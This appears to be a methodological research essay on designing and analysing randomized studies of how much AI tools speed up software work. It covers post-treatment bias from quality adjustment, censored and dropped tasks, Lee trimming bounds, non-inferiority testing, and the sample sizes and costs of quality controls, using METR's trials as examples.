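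Epoch says its figures are only an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or build something different. This holds only if the judges' estimates of the hours are accurate. A judge who underestimates how long hard changes take could push the total below the true saving.

Extras make AI look faster here, because the study counts them at the time they would have taken by hand. Scope creep in a timed trial has the opposite effect, since the minutes spent on extras make AI look slower. METR handles the distinction in its survey by asking about value separately from speed, and defines value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". That is the right question to ask about the charts, though the answer is a matter of opinion.

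Setting the tasks in advance is a firmer solution. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed collection of tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take someone without AI. People are then timed doing the tasks with the latest AI tools. The proposal's example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated at 80 hours. Because the task specifies what to build, extras such as charts don't count. But any error in the estimate changes the measured speedup by the same factor. If someone with an agent builds the interpreter in one hour, the measured speedup is 80x, but if the estimate was 2.5 times too high, the true speedup is 32x.

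The estimate of unaided time cancels out when a study compares two AI tools. If one group takes two hours with an older model and another takes one hour with a newer model, the newer model gives a 2x speedup over the older one whether the unaided time is 80 hours or 32. METR's pilot gives the same kind of result, which is much more reliable than either model's estimated speedup over working without AI.

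The larger multiples won't be credible unless engineers do some of the work without AI. The researchers could pay them to do a random sample of the tasks or merged changes, then compare their times with the estimates. The engineers should get the requirements and the tests but not the finished code, since copying out a solution is much faster than finding one. The sample should include some of the largest jobs, because a few 40-hour estimates can account for most of the hours that AI appears to have saved.

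## Adjusting for quality after the data are in

Researchers often discover a quality gap only when the study is over. Suppose reviewers have scored every output and the AI arm's scores are lower. If the researchers then add the score to the regression, beside the AI variable and the developer's forecast, to estimate the effect of AI at equal quality, they can easily make the estimate worse.

### Why controlling for quality backfires

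The forecast is safe to include because the developer makes it before the coin toss, so AI can't have changed it. The quality score comes afterwards, and AI affects it.

In a diagram of the problem, AI access and the hidden difficulty of the task each have arrows to both quality and time. Difficulty has these arrows because hard tasks take longer and come out worse. No arrow joins AI access and difficulty, because a coin flip determined which tasks got AI. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* uses a similar diagram for a medical trial, where treatment and age both affect whether a patient survives, and age also affects survivors' quality of life.

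Comparing outputs with the same score brings back the link between AI and difficulty that the coin toss removed. Suppose easy tasks take 60 minutes and hard ones 180, with or without AI. Without AI, easy tasks score 8 out of 10 and hard ones 6. AI makes people careless and lowers their scores by two points, so with AI easy tasks score 6 and hard ones 4. The only score that appears in both arms is 6. Outputs with that score come from hard tasks without AI and easy tasks with it, so the adjusted comparison is 180 minutes against 60. AI looks 3x faster, although it saved no time and made the work worse. A regression of time on AI and score gives the same two-hour saving.

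The adjustment moves the estimate in the wrong direction. The unadjusted speedup is 1x, and the fixed-quality speedup must be lower, since people with AI would need extra time to regain the two points. We need to know how much longer it takes to raise the score on the *same* task, but the regression estimates this by comparing different tasks, and across tasks, higher scores go with shorter times. If AI had instead raised every score by two points, matching outputs by score would pair easy tasks done without AI with hard tasks done with it, and AI would look 3x slower.

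Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, produced this kind of distortion on purpose. They showed about 1,200 people a short biography of a judge, and a random half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. When the researchers controlled for how far people thought the judge's politics were from their own, the effect shrank to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. Among people who felt close to her politically, the Trump detail appeared to raise support by 0.26. It had made her seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than the people who felt close to her in the other group.

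The mistake is common. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental papers in three leading political science journals had controlled for or selected on a variable the treatment could have changed.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing groups at the same value of a variable measured after treatment generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) notes that controlling for such a variable is sometimes harmless and can even improve precision, but recommends avoiding it as a rule. In a speedup study, the clearest harmless case is when AI doesn't affect quality, and then there is no quality gap to adjust for.

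Measuring difficulty better before tasks are randomly assigned helps. In METR's 2025 trial, the developers' forecasts had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times on tasks done without AI, so they accounted for only about a third of the variation. Much of the rest could be difficulty that the forecasts missed. But asking more questions beforehand can change how people react to the treatment, a problem that Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyze in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. For example, a developer who has just predicted that AI will halve the time on a task might stop early to make the prediction come true.

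### Timing only the tasks that pass

Throwing out failed work and timing only the rest is the same mistake, though it looks like good practice. Suppose that in both arms half of the tasks are easy and take 60 minutes, and half are hard and take 180. People without AI pass every task, while people with AI pass all the easy tasks but only a third of the hard ones.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
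| Easy tasks that pass (60 min) | 50% of all tasks | 50% of all tasks |
| Hard tasks that pass (180 min) | 50% of all tasks | 17% of all tasks |
| Tasks that fail (180 min) | None | 33% of all tasks |
| Mean time, all tasks | 120 min | 120 min |
| Mean time, passed tasks only | 120 min | 90 min |

Comparing only the passes gives a speedup of 120/90, or 1.33x, even though AI saved no time, because three quarters of the AI arm's passes are easy tasks, compared with half of the other arm's. Taking logarithms hardly changes the result (1.32x), and neither does recruiting more people. All the failures are in the AI arm, so a regression that keeps them and adds a pass-or-fail variable still compares only the passes, and gives exactly 1.33x again.

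Grading only finished work has the same flaw. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment that emailed election officials under Latino and non-Latino white names, then compared how friendly the replies were. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails from Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The officials who replied to Latino names may therefore have differed from those who replied to white names, so the friendliness of their replies isn't a fair comparison. Likewise, if people without AI give up on their worst tasks, the work they do finish will look good.

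### Unfinished tasks as censored times

A task that fails the quality bar would need more time than was already spent on it to pass, so researchers can treat that time as censored. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, can include such times. Whenever tasks pass, the method calculates what share of the tasks still running they make up, then uses these shares to build a curve of the share of tasks yet to pass over time.

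In the example, half of the AI arm's tasks pass at 60 minutes. A third of those still running pass at 180 minutes, which leaves 1/2 × 2/3, or a third of all tasks, unfinished. Without AI, all tasks are finished by then. The curves are identical until 180 minutes, when the AI arm falls behind, so the false speedup disappears. The time the last third would take is still unknown. If each failed task needed another hour, the mean time with AI would be 140 minutes and the fixed-quality speedup would be 0.86x.

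To go beyond the observed times, or to handle tasks that stop at different points, survival analysis has to assume that tasks stopped unfinished at a given moment would have taken about as long as those still running. This is reasonable if everyone's session ends after eight hours, but wrong if people choose which tasks to abandon, because they abandon the ones that are going badly.

Suppose ten tasks done without AI are still unfinished after two hours. The developers give up on five that would have taken ten hours each, and finish the other five at the three-hour mark. Survival analysis treats the abandoned tasks as if they would have taken as long as the finished ones, so it estimates an average of three hours instead of the true 6.5. If the same tasks all take three hours with AI, the true speedup is 2.2x, but the study reports 1x.

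A safer comparison counts abandoned tasks as not passed and measures the share of all assigned tasks that passed within, say, four hours. In this example, half pass without AI and all pass with it. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* points out that nobody disputes the causal meaning of such probabilities after a randomized treatment. But they mix two effects, a drawback that *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) explains for outcomes that combine survival with something else. A higher share by four hours could mean that AI makes people faster, or that it stops them giving up. If more than half of the tasks pass in each arm, the researchers can also compare median times, provided the abandoned tasks would all have taken longer than the median.

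### Worst-case bounds

Researchers can calculate the speedup using the shortest and longest possible times for the missing tasks, rather than assuming a single time. In the worked example, the AI arm's failed tasks had already used 180 minutes. In the best case they were about to pass, which makes the mean 120 minutes and the speedup 1.0x. Times have no natural upper limit, so researchers have to choose one. If no task would take more than eight hours, the worst mean is 220 minutes and the speedup is 0.55x.

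The range from 0.55x to 1.0x is wide, but it excludes the false 1.33x only because the researchers kept the times on failed tasks. If they had logged times only for tasks that passed, the failed tasks could have taken anywhere from zero to eight hours, and the range would be 0.55x to 2.0x.

Worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful when many results are missing. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2008) studied whether Job Corps, an American training program for disadvantaged young people, raised hourly wages. The program was randomly assigned, but only people with jobs have wages, and the program affected who had a job. After four years, more than 40% of the sample had no job. When Lee filled in the missing wages with the lowest and highest plausible values, the effect on log wages could be anywhere from −0.75 to +0.80.

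### Tasks that would pass either way

Some missing completion times may not exist. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes censored outcomes, which exist but weren't recorded, from outcomes that are undefined because the subject died. If a participant stops at five o'clock on a task they could have finished with more time, the completion time is censored. The speedup is undefined for a task they could never have finished without AI, because there is no unassisted completion time to compare against.

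Principal stratification deals with this by sorting tasks into four groups: those that would pass in both arms, only with AI, only without it, and in neither arm. A speedup is well defined only for the tasks that would pass in both arms. In the worked example, this group consists of all the easy tasks and a third of the hard ones. They average 90 minutes in both arms, so the speedup is 1.0x.

We can't identify the tasks that would pass both with and without AI. Each task goes to only one arm, so if a hard task passed without AI, we don't know whether it would have passed with it. Randomization lets us estimate the pass rate in each arm, but not the share of tasks that would pass in both. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains the same problem for patients who would survive under either treatment. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated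 by Death* (2016) describes ways to estimate the effect using information about the subjects, but these methods need further assumptions.

Lee's solution was to set bounds by trimming. If AI never turns a failure into a pass, every pass in the AI arm would also have passed without AI. The other arm's passes include some extra tasks that AI would have spoiled, and the pass rates show how many:

share to trim = (higher pass rate − lower pass rate) / higher pass rate

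The share of times to remove here is (1 − 2/3)/1, or a third. The researchers don't know which third to remove, so they try both extremes. Removing the slowest third of the times without AI leaves a mean of 90 minutes, and removing the fastest third leaves 150. With AI the mean is 90, so the speedup lies between 1.0x and 1.67x. The correct answer is 1.0x, the bottom of that range, and the misleading 1.33x is in the middle.

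Trimming worked much better on the Job Corps data. At week 90, it put the effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%, because the program had hardly changed how many people had jobs by then. At four years, Lee could still rule out a fall of more than 3.7% or a rise of more than 11.2%.

Trimming depends on AI changing passes in one direction only, which is doubtful in software. AI might help a developer pass a task that uses an unfamiliar library, but make him fail another by introducing a plausible bug that he misses. If 80% of tasks pass in each arm, the formula trims nothing and treats the two sets of passes as comparable, even though as few as 60% of tasks might pass both with and without AI. Without the one-direction assumption, the researchers would have to trim up to a quarter of the passes from each arm. If the two pass rates add up to 100% or less, there may be no tasks that pass both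 ways, and trimming gives no information.

Semenova (2020), in *Better Lee Bounds*, shows that the one-direction assumption fails for Job Corps itself. Her method uses information from before the randomization, lets the direction differ between groups, and can also narrow the bounds. If the researchers in the worked example had recorded which tasks were hard before the coin toss, they could have trimmed easy and hard tasks separately. Easy tasks need no trimming and all the hard ones take 180 minutes, so the range would shrink to exactly 1.0x. Real tasks don't divide so cleanly into easy and hard. Yang and Ding (2018), in *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption*, concede that many such bounds are too wide to be useful, and narrow theirs with detailed records of when patients died. A log of when each participant gave up might similarly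 narrow the bounds in a speedup study.

Even a precise estimate of the speedup on tasks that would pass with or without AI covers only part of what AI does. It leaves out the tasks that AI spoils, and it leaves out what may be AI's main benefit, which is helping people finish jobs they would otherwise abandon. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool also can't tell in advance which tasks would pass either way.

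### Scores that combine speed and accuracy

Psychologists sometimes avoid these complications by combining speed and accuracy into one score. The most popular is the inverse efficiency score, the mean time on correct answers divided by the share of answers that are correct. In the worked example, it is 120/1 = 120 without AI and 90/(2/3) = 135 with AI, a speedup of 0.89x. The similar rate-correct score divides the number of correct answers by the total time spent, including time on failures. It gives a speedup of 0.67x on the same data.

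The two scores disagree because they implicitly assume different repair times for failed tasks. The inverse efficiency score assumes that each failed task needs another 45 minutes, while the rate-correct score assumes another 180, which amounts to doing the task again. Neither figure comes from the study, so it would be better to state a repair time openly, where readers can dispute it.

Liesefeld and Janczyk (2018), in *Combining speed and accuracy to control for speed-accuracy trade-offs*, tested several combined scores on simulated people whose ability and caution they could set separately. In one illustration, two groups had equal ability, but one was far more cautious. The cautious group got 98% of its answers right and the other group 71%. Their inverse efficiency scores were 638 and 496, so the less cautious group looked about 1.3 times faster after adjusting for accuracy. Across the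 full simulations, differences in caution alone produced large false effects in both the inverse efficiency and rate-correct scores.

Liesefeld and Janczyk prefer a balanced score, which expresses accuracy and time as distances from the study's average, in standard deviations, and subtracts one from the other. It was much less sensitive to caution, but still gave false positives in over half of their comparisons of three conditions. A more basic problem for an uplift study is that the score has no units, so a company that has promised to act at 2x can't easily tell whether a score of 0.4 meets that threshold. The same person's score also changes when other people join the sample.

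According to *Combining Speed and Accuracy in Cognitive Psychology* (2011), the inverse efficiency score also usually increased the variance in existing datasets, so much that it became less interesting than the two measures it combined. The paper recommends against analyzing it alone. The added variance is an even bigger problem in speedup studies, which are already short of data.

### Testing that quality is no worse

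If the arms produce work of equal quality, no adjustment is needed. Many papers try to show equal quality by reporting no significant difference, but a small enough study is likely to miss even a large difference.

A non-inferiority test instead puts the burden of proof on the claim that quality did not drop meaningfully. The researchers choose a margin in advance, the largest drop they will treat as no real difference. They calculate a confidence interval for the drop and call the AI arm's work non-inferior only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

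Suppose the margin is ten percentage points, and reviewers pass 90% of the work done without AI and 86% of the work done with it.

| Tasks in each arm | Drop in pass rate | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 points | 5-point rise to 13-point drop | No | No |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 1- to 7-point drop | Yes | Yes |

The smaller study finds no significant difference but can't exclude a drop of 13 points. The larger one shows that quality is worse, but by less than the researchers had agreed would matter. Researchers have to set this margin before they see the interval, because otherwise they could choose a margin just above it.

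A sensible margin for the drop in pass rate depends on how much that drop would change the speedup. If tasks take 120 minutes without AI and 60 with it, and repairing a failed output takes an hour, a ten-point drop adds six minutes to the average AI-assisted task and lowers the speedup from 2x to 1.8x. If 1.8x would lead to a different decision, a ten-point margin is too generous. However, narrow margins need a lot of tasks.

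The test has to cover every assigned task, since leaving out abandoned work brings back the selection problem. Poor measurement also makes the test easier to pass, because graders who can't tell good work from bad will find the two arms nearly equal. A study that relies on non-inferiority should therefore first show that its graders catch planted faults. Passing the test doesn't correct the speedup for any quality difference that remains within the margin.

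The 2025 trial shows why the usual test isn't enough. AI-assisted work took six more minutes of revision after review, a difference that wasn't statistically significant and that Becker and colleagues call minor. But with that difference, a test of whether first submissions were equally good would have failed at any margin below six minutes, whatever the sample size.

### Missing tasks in METR's trials

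The same trial shows that it matters why data are missing. Becker and colleagues had no review times for 27 of their 246 completed tasks. Developers never finished another 13 tasks and deliberately dropped 24 more.

The unreviewed tasks did little harm, since even adding an hour of revisions to all of them in one arm kept the slowdown between 14% and 23%. The developers had already timed the main work, and if half of the 27 were in the AI arm, an extra hour on each would add only about six minutes to that arm's average. (The paper attaches the 14% to the extra hour on AI tasks, but more time with AI should mean a bigger slowdown, so the two figures seem to have changed places.)

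Developers left seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it. To check how much these affected the result, the researchers looked only at developers who had finished every task, and found a 21% slowdown. The slowdown was also 21% among developers who had finished all their AI tasks, but 42% among those who had finished all their no-AI tasks.

These checks select developers by something that happened after tasks were randomly assigned, so they have the same flaw they were meant to detect. A developer who by chance was assigned easy no-AI tasks is more likely to finish them all. Keeping only such developers makes work without AI look faster and work with AI look slower by comparison, which is the same direction as the 42% result. With so few developers, that result could also be due to chance.

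The dropped tasks could matter most. Developers dropped 11 of the 24 because they were too hard, five because they were no longer relevant, and three because somebody else had done them. Suppose all 11 hard tasks had been no-AI tasks, and each would have taken five times as long as a finished task with the same forecast. Including them would cut the slowdown from 19% to about 3%. If they had all been AI tasks, it would rise to about 34%. Neither extreme is likely, since the developers said they hadn't dropped tasks because of AI, and the researchers' review of the tasks supported this. But the range is far wider than 14% to 23%, and the paper's discussion of dropped tasks gives the reasons without saying how many tasks came from each arm.

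In the 2026 follow-up, random assignment to AI or no AI clearly affected who finished. In the most extreme case, a developer completed none of the no-AI tasks, so researchers can only compare that developer's AI tasks with other people's work. Filling in the average no-AI time would mean assuming that someone who wouldn't do the work without AI is typical of those who did.

Trimming suits this situation better, because it's plausible that AI mostly made people more willing to finish tasks. If developers completed 90% of AI tasks and 75% of the others, the researchers would trim either the fastest or the slowest sixth of the AI times. They can't trim for tasks that developers never submitted, because nobody counted those tasks. TFD's reanalysis tried a generous allowance for selection, but TFD says it can't truly correct for tasks with no data.

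### A recommended order of analysis

The researchers should write the plan before the first coin toss, including the quality bar and the non-inferiority margin. Once the data are in, a reasonable order is:

1. Account for every assigned task. For each arm, count the tasks that passed, failed, ran out of time, were dropped or never got a review, with the reasons and the minutes spent.
2. Compare quality across all assigned tasks and run the non-inferiority test.
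3. Estimate the observed speedup from all recorded times, whether or not the work passed, and adjust only for things measured before the coin toss.
4. Have participants repair a random sample of the failed outputs, under the same AI rules as before, and time them. This replaces the most important guess with a measurement, and is worth more than any of the statistical methods.
5. Plot the share of assigned tasks that had passed by each point in time, counting abandoned tasks as not passed.
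6. Calculate worst-case bounds for whatever is still missing. Add trimming bounds if AI probably changed passes in only one direction, and say that they apply only to tasks that would pass either way.

Combined scores can go in an appendix, if anywhere.

Researchers should publish any speedup alongside the pass rates, the number of missing tasks in each arm, and the range of speedups consistent with those missing tasks. In the worked example, they would report an observed speedup of 1.0x and a fall in the pass rate from 100% to 67%. They would also report a fixed-quality speedup of 0.86x if the sampled repairs took an hour on average. If a company has promised to act at 2x and the range runs from 1.6x to 2.4x, the researchers should report that they can't tell whether the company has reached the threshold.

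## What quality controls cost

Reviews, repairs and reruns make a speedup estimate fairer, but they cost money. They also add noise to the recorded times, so a study needs more tasks to reach the same precision. METR's 2025 trial provides enough detail to estimate both the added expense and the number of extra tasks.

### How many tasks a study needs

The trial's 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% more time with AI, which is 0.020 to 0.329 in logarithms. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error was 0.079. With 136 tasks in one arm and 110 in the other,

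standard error = σ × √(1/136 + 1/110), so σ = 0.079 / 0.128 ≈ 0.62

Here σ is the residual standard deviation, which measures the variation in log times left after accounting for AI and the developer's forecast. A σ of 0.62 means that about two thirds of tasks took between 0.54 and 1.85 times as long as the equation predicts. That is a lot of noise, even though the developers were experienced and knew the code well.

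The usual formula for the number of tasks in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where *d* is the difference the study needs to detect, in logarithms. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The formula assumes equal arms and independent tasks. For a speedup of 1.5x against no effect, *d* is log 1.5, or 0.41. For 2x against 1.5x, it is log(2/1.5), or 0.29.

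Suppose review and rework add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. This figure is a guess, but a modest one, since noise of that size typically changes a task's time by a factor of up to 1.35 in either direction. Variances add, so σ² rises from 0.379 to 0.469 and the study needs 24% more tasks.

| What the study has to detect | Tasks per arm without the extra noise | Tasks per arm with it |
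|---|---|---|
| 2x against no effect | 12 | 15 |
| 1.5x against no effect | 36 | 45 |
| 2x against 1.5x | 72 | 89 |
| 1.2x against no effect | 179 | 221 |

Large speedups are easy to detect, but a company that has promised to act at a 2x speedup must also distinguish one large speedup from another, which is harder.

These sample sizes may be too small for current tools. METR's second trial had more than 800 tasks, but its intervals were still wide. Pooling the two intervals it reported and assuming equal arms gives a σ of about 0.8, which would raise the 36 tasks per arm to about 61 and the 72 to about 121. The spread could come from agents that finish some jobs in minutes and waste hours on others, or from developers who struggled to report their time while running several agents.

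A stricter standard of evidence also requires more tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts 33 guidelines from fields with a longer history of trials, sets a 0.5% significance level for novel causal claims instead of the usual 5%. That raises the number of tasks needed per arm from 45 and 89 to 76 and 151. The 2025 slowdown would not meet this standard, because its confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.03.

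### Failed tasks and repeated people

If a fifth of tasks never produce a usable time, researchers have to start 56 tasks per arm to end up with 45, and about 111 to end up with 89. Starting the extra tasks restores the precision but doesn't remove any bias from hard tasks failing more often.

ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that METR averaged only the successful human attempts when it estimated the length of task that AI models can complete. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the estimates by 28% to 47%.

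Several tasks from the same person also give less information than the same number from different people. If each person works in only one arm, the required number of tasks goes up by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from some people being faster than others. With ten tasks each and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 45 tasks per arm become 85 and 89 become 169. This is why METR notes that randomizing developers instead of tasks would have lower power.

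Having everyone work in both arms cancels differences in personal speed, which may be small anyway. Becker and colleagues found that once they had the forecast for a task, knowing which developer did it explained little more about how long it took. But people can also differ in how much AI helps them. In the trial's estimates, AI slowed about three quarters of the developers and sped up the rest, though some of that spread must be chance.

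If the true speedups vary between people with a standard deviation of τ in logarithms, and the study has *J* people, the formula becomes

n = 2σ² / [(*d*/2.8)² − τ²/*J*]

If τ is 0.3 and the typical speedup is 1.5x, about two thirds of people have a speedup between 1.1x and 2x. At that τ, a study with 16 developers needs 190 tasks per arm instead of 89 to tell a 2x speedup from 1.5x. With eight developers, no number of tasks is enough, because even precise measurements of those eight people's speedups would reveal too little about everyone else's.

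Adding developers is therefore often cheaper than adding tasks. With 40 developers instead of 16, a study needs 113 tasks per arm rather than 190. In the 2025 trial, each developer spent less than five hours on calls, surveys and other overhead, paid at $150 an hour. At that rate, the 24 extra developers would cost at most $18,000 in overhead and save 154 tasks across the two arms, worth $46,200 at two hours each. But developers are hard to recruit. Becker and colleagues started with 51 who filled in an interest survey, narrowed them down to about 20, and ended with 16.

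A similar problem arises between studies, since another team would choose different people, projects and rules. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the 2025 result on the assumption that AI trials vary as much as medical or economic ones do. In one version of the model, the average effect across such trials could be anywhere from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase. That range is speculative, because there is only one trial and the assumed variation comes from other fields. But adding tasks to the same study would not reduce this uncertainty, which is a good reason to split a large budget between two teams.

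### Showing that quality is equal

Showing that AI didn't lower quality can take far more data than showing that it saved time. Say 80% of tasks pass review in both arms, and the researchers want a non-inferiority test to rule out a drop of ten percentage points. With a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, they need

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 198 tasks per arm

Detecting a ten-point difference in pass rates takes more than five times the 36 tasks per arm needed to detect a 1.5x speedup. A pass or fail carries much less information than a time in minutes, and ten points is small compared with how much pass rates vary by chance.

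| Pass rate in both arms | Margin | Tasks per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 points | 59 |
| 90% | 10 points | 111 |
| 80% | 10 points | 198 |
| 80% | 5 points | 791 |

Reviewers' mistakes further increase the number of tasks needed. If reviewers accept 90% of good work and 10% of bad work, a true ten-point drop in the pass rate is recorded as only eight points. The researchers then have to use an eight-point margin on the recorded pass rates, which raises the requirement from 198 tasks per arm to 372.

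Small studies can't show that accuracy held up to within ten points. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomized study in which five people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers, with and without an AI agent. The study found a statistically significant gain from AI, but the researchers couldn't assess whether the reproductions were right because they had no known correct results to compare them with. Even with an answer key, 20 papers would have been far too few to show that accuracy had held up that closely.

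*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after trying out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, that seeking statistical power makes no sense for uplift studies, because nobody currently uses them for a yes-or-no decision and watching how people work with AI is more informative. Watching a few sessions is a good idea and takes little effort. But a promise to take precautions at a 2x speedup requires a yes-or-no decision, and a description of how people behave can't show whether the speedup is 1.5x or 2x.

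### The bill

METR's 246 tasks averaged two hours. At $150 an hour, the working time comes to about $74,000. Paying a reviewer for one hour per task at the same rate adds about $37,000, a 50% increase.

A new study aimed at the 2x threshold can use the same figures. The table leaves out variation between people, and including it would raise the figure in every row.

| What the study does | Tasks in total | Working time | Review | Total |
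|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells 2x from 1.5x, with no quality controls | 144 | $43,200 | None | $43,200 |
| Does the same with review and rework | 178 | $53,400 | $26,700 | $80,100 |
| Also rules out a ten-point drop in the pass rate | 396 | $118,800 | $59,400 | $178,200 |

Adding review nearly doubles the cost. Most of the increase goes to the reviewers, and about $10,000 goes to the extra tasks needed to make up for the noise. Proving that quality is equal more than doubles the cost again.

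Other controls have their own costs:

- Writing tests depends on how often the study reuses each task. If the researchers spend eight hours on each of a dozen set tasks, they pay $14,400. If participants bring 178 different tasks of their own, even three hours each costs $80,100, as much as the rest of the study. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks spent over 40 hours on each, which would come to $72,000 for a dozen.
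- A second grader for every task costs another $26,700. Having the second grader check a fifth of the tasks costs about $5,400 and still gives a rough idea of how often graders disagree.
- Recordings are cheap to make but expensive to use. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds, and could use only 84 of those hours after checking for problems such as broken video and mismatched times. Watching 143 hours at normal speed would cost $21,450 at the developers' rate.

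Delay costs little money but makes the results less current. When the 2025 trial ended, reviewers still hadn't reached 27 tasks. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and stronger models were available by the time the paper appeared in July. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version fixed during a trial. This is sound advice, but it means the tested model gets a month older for every month spent waiting for reviews or repairs.

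Strict rules also drive people away. If a long checklist, two timers and a request to come back for repairs make a quarter of the participants quit, the study drops from 178 tasks to about 134, and the chance of telling a 2x speedup from a 1.5x speedup falls from 80% to 68%. The loss would be worse if the people who quit were the ones AI helps most.

Saving on pay can have the same effect. If the tasks in METR's second trial also averaged two hours, cutting the rate from $150 to $50 an hour saved about $160,000 on 800 tasks. But the lower pay seems to have worsened the trial's selection problems, so the cut was probably a false economy. METR is now considering options including a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay.

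### When a control is worth its noise

An estimate can be wrong because of bias, which pushes every repetition of the study in the same direction, or because of chance, which averages out over repetitions. The expected squared error combines the two:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

A control is therefore worth having, leaving money aside, when the squared bias it removes is larger than the variance it adds.

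The draft that needed another 26 minutes of work had a bias of a factor of 1.43, or 0.36 in logarithms, which squares to 0.13. In a study the size of METR's, review noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 adds 0.09 × (1/136 + 1/110), or about 0.0015, to the variance. The quality control therefore removes almost 90 times as much squared error as it adds. Even with ten tasks per arm, it adds only 0.018 to the variance.

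If a study doesn't control for quality, adding more tasks won't correct its speedup estimate. In the example, the observed speedup is 1.67x and the correct value is 1.16x. With as many tasks as METR had, the 95% interval around the observed speedup would run from 1.43x to 1.95x. With four times as many, it would run from 1.54x to 1.80x, which still excludes the correct value.

In ErnestScribbler's analysis of METR's time estimates, allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the estimates by a factor of 2.3.

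The comparison is less one-sided on a fixed budget, because the researchers could spend the review money on more tasks. For $80,100, they can run 89 tasks per arm with review or about 133 without it. The variance is 0.0105 with review and 0.0057 without, a difference of 0.0049. Review is the better purchase if it removes a log bias of more than √0.0049, or 0.07, a distortion of about 7%. On a task that takes an hour with AI, that's four minutes of missing work.

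A bias of 0.36 is far above this threshold, and review that removed only half of it would still be worth paying for. But the 0.36 comes from a rough estimate of how much repair an early-2025 agent's drafts needed. If a current tool leaves only three minutes of work undone on an hour-long task, the study should spend the money on more tasks instead. If the same tool finishes in 15 minutes and leaves the same three minutes of work undone, the bias is 0.18 and review is worth paying for again.

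A pilot can give a rough estimate of the bias before the study. Reviewing and repairing 20 outputs from each arm would cost $6,000 for the reviewers' time, plus the cost of the repairs. With the same assumed noise, the standard error of the estimated log bias would be just under 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish a log bias of 0.36 from zero, but not one of 0.07.

### Reviewing a random subset

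Researchers can time every task but review only some, then use the average rework in each arm's reviewed tasks to correct the rest of that arm. Reviewing fewer tasks makes the correction noisier, so the study needs more tasks, which offsets part of the savings. If researchers review a share *f* of the tasks, the variance per task becomes 0.379 + 0.09/*f*.

| Share reviewed | Tasks needed to tell 2x from 1.5x | Total cost with a one-hour review | Total cost with a five-hour rerun |
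|---|---|---|---|
| All | 178 | $80,100 | $186,900 |
| Half | 212 | $79,500 | $143,100 |
| A third | 246 | $86,100 | $135,300 |

If each review takes one hour, reviewing only a subset of the tasks saves almost nothing, and reviewing only a third costs more than reviewing them all. If each review takes five hours, as rerunning an experiment might, reviewing a third of the tasks cuts the total cost by more than a quarter.

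Reviewing only a subset can also miss rare, serious faults. If one output in 100 has a fault that invalidates its result, a review of all 246 tasks has a 92% chance of including at least one, and a review of 82 has a 56% chance. Because most outputs go unreviewed, researchers can correct the average but can't tell whether each task met the quality bar.

METR used both these methods to save time when maintainers reviewed code for its March 2026 study. Five models each attempted 95 issues, making 475 changes, which were tested before review. The maintainers reviewed the 265 changes that passed and only 31 of the 210 that failed, which spared them 179 reviews. The 31 failures covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one. That is reassuring, but with so few issues the true share of such issues could be almost one in five.

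To save more time, METR had the maintainers review a random half of the 95 human-written changes, which is one reason the 68% acceptance rate is so uncertain. Reviewing all 95 would have narrowed the plausible range from 54–80% to roughly 58–77%. Every model's adjusted score depends on this rate, so the other 48 reviews would probably have been worth the time.

### AI graders checked against people

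An AI grader can read every output for very little money. Finding out how far to trust it is expensive, because people have to check its grades. If they check 40 outputs from each arm and disagree with the AI grader on 10% of them, the correction to the difference in pass rates has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is larger than the 10-point drop the study is meant to rule out.

It takes even more checking to show that the AI grader is equally lenient with both arms. Suppose it wrongly passes 10% of the bad outputs from people without AI and 20% of those from people with AI. Detecting that gap takes about 196 bad outputs from each arm. If only a fifth of outputs are bad, human graders would have to check about 980 outputs from each arm to find that many, which would leave little need for the AI grader.

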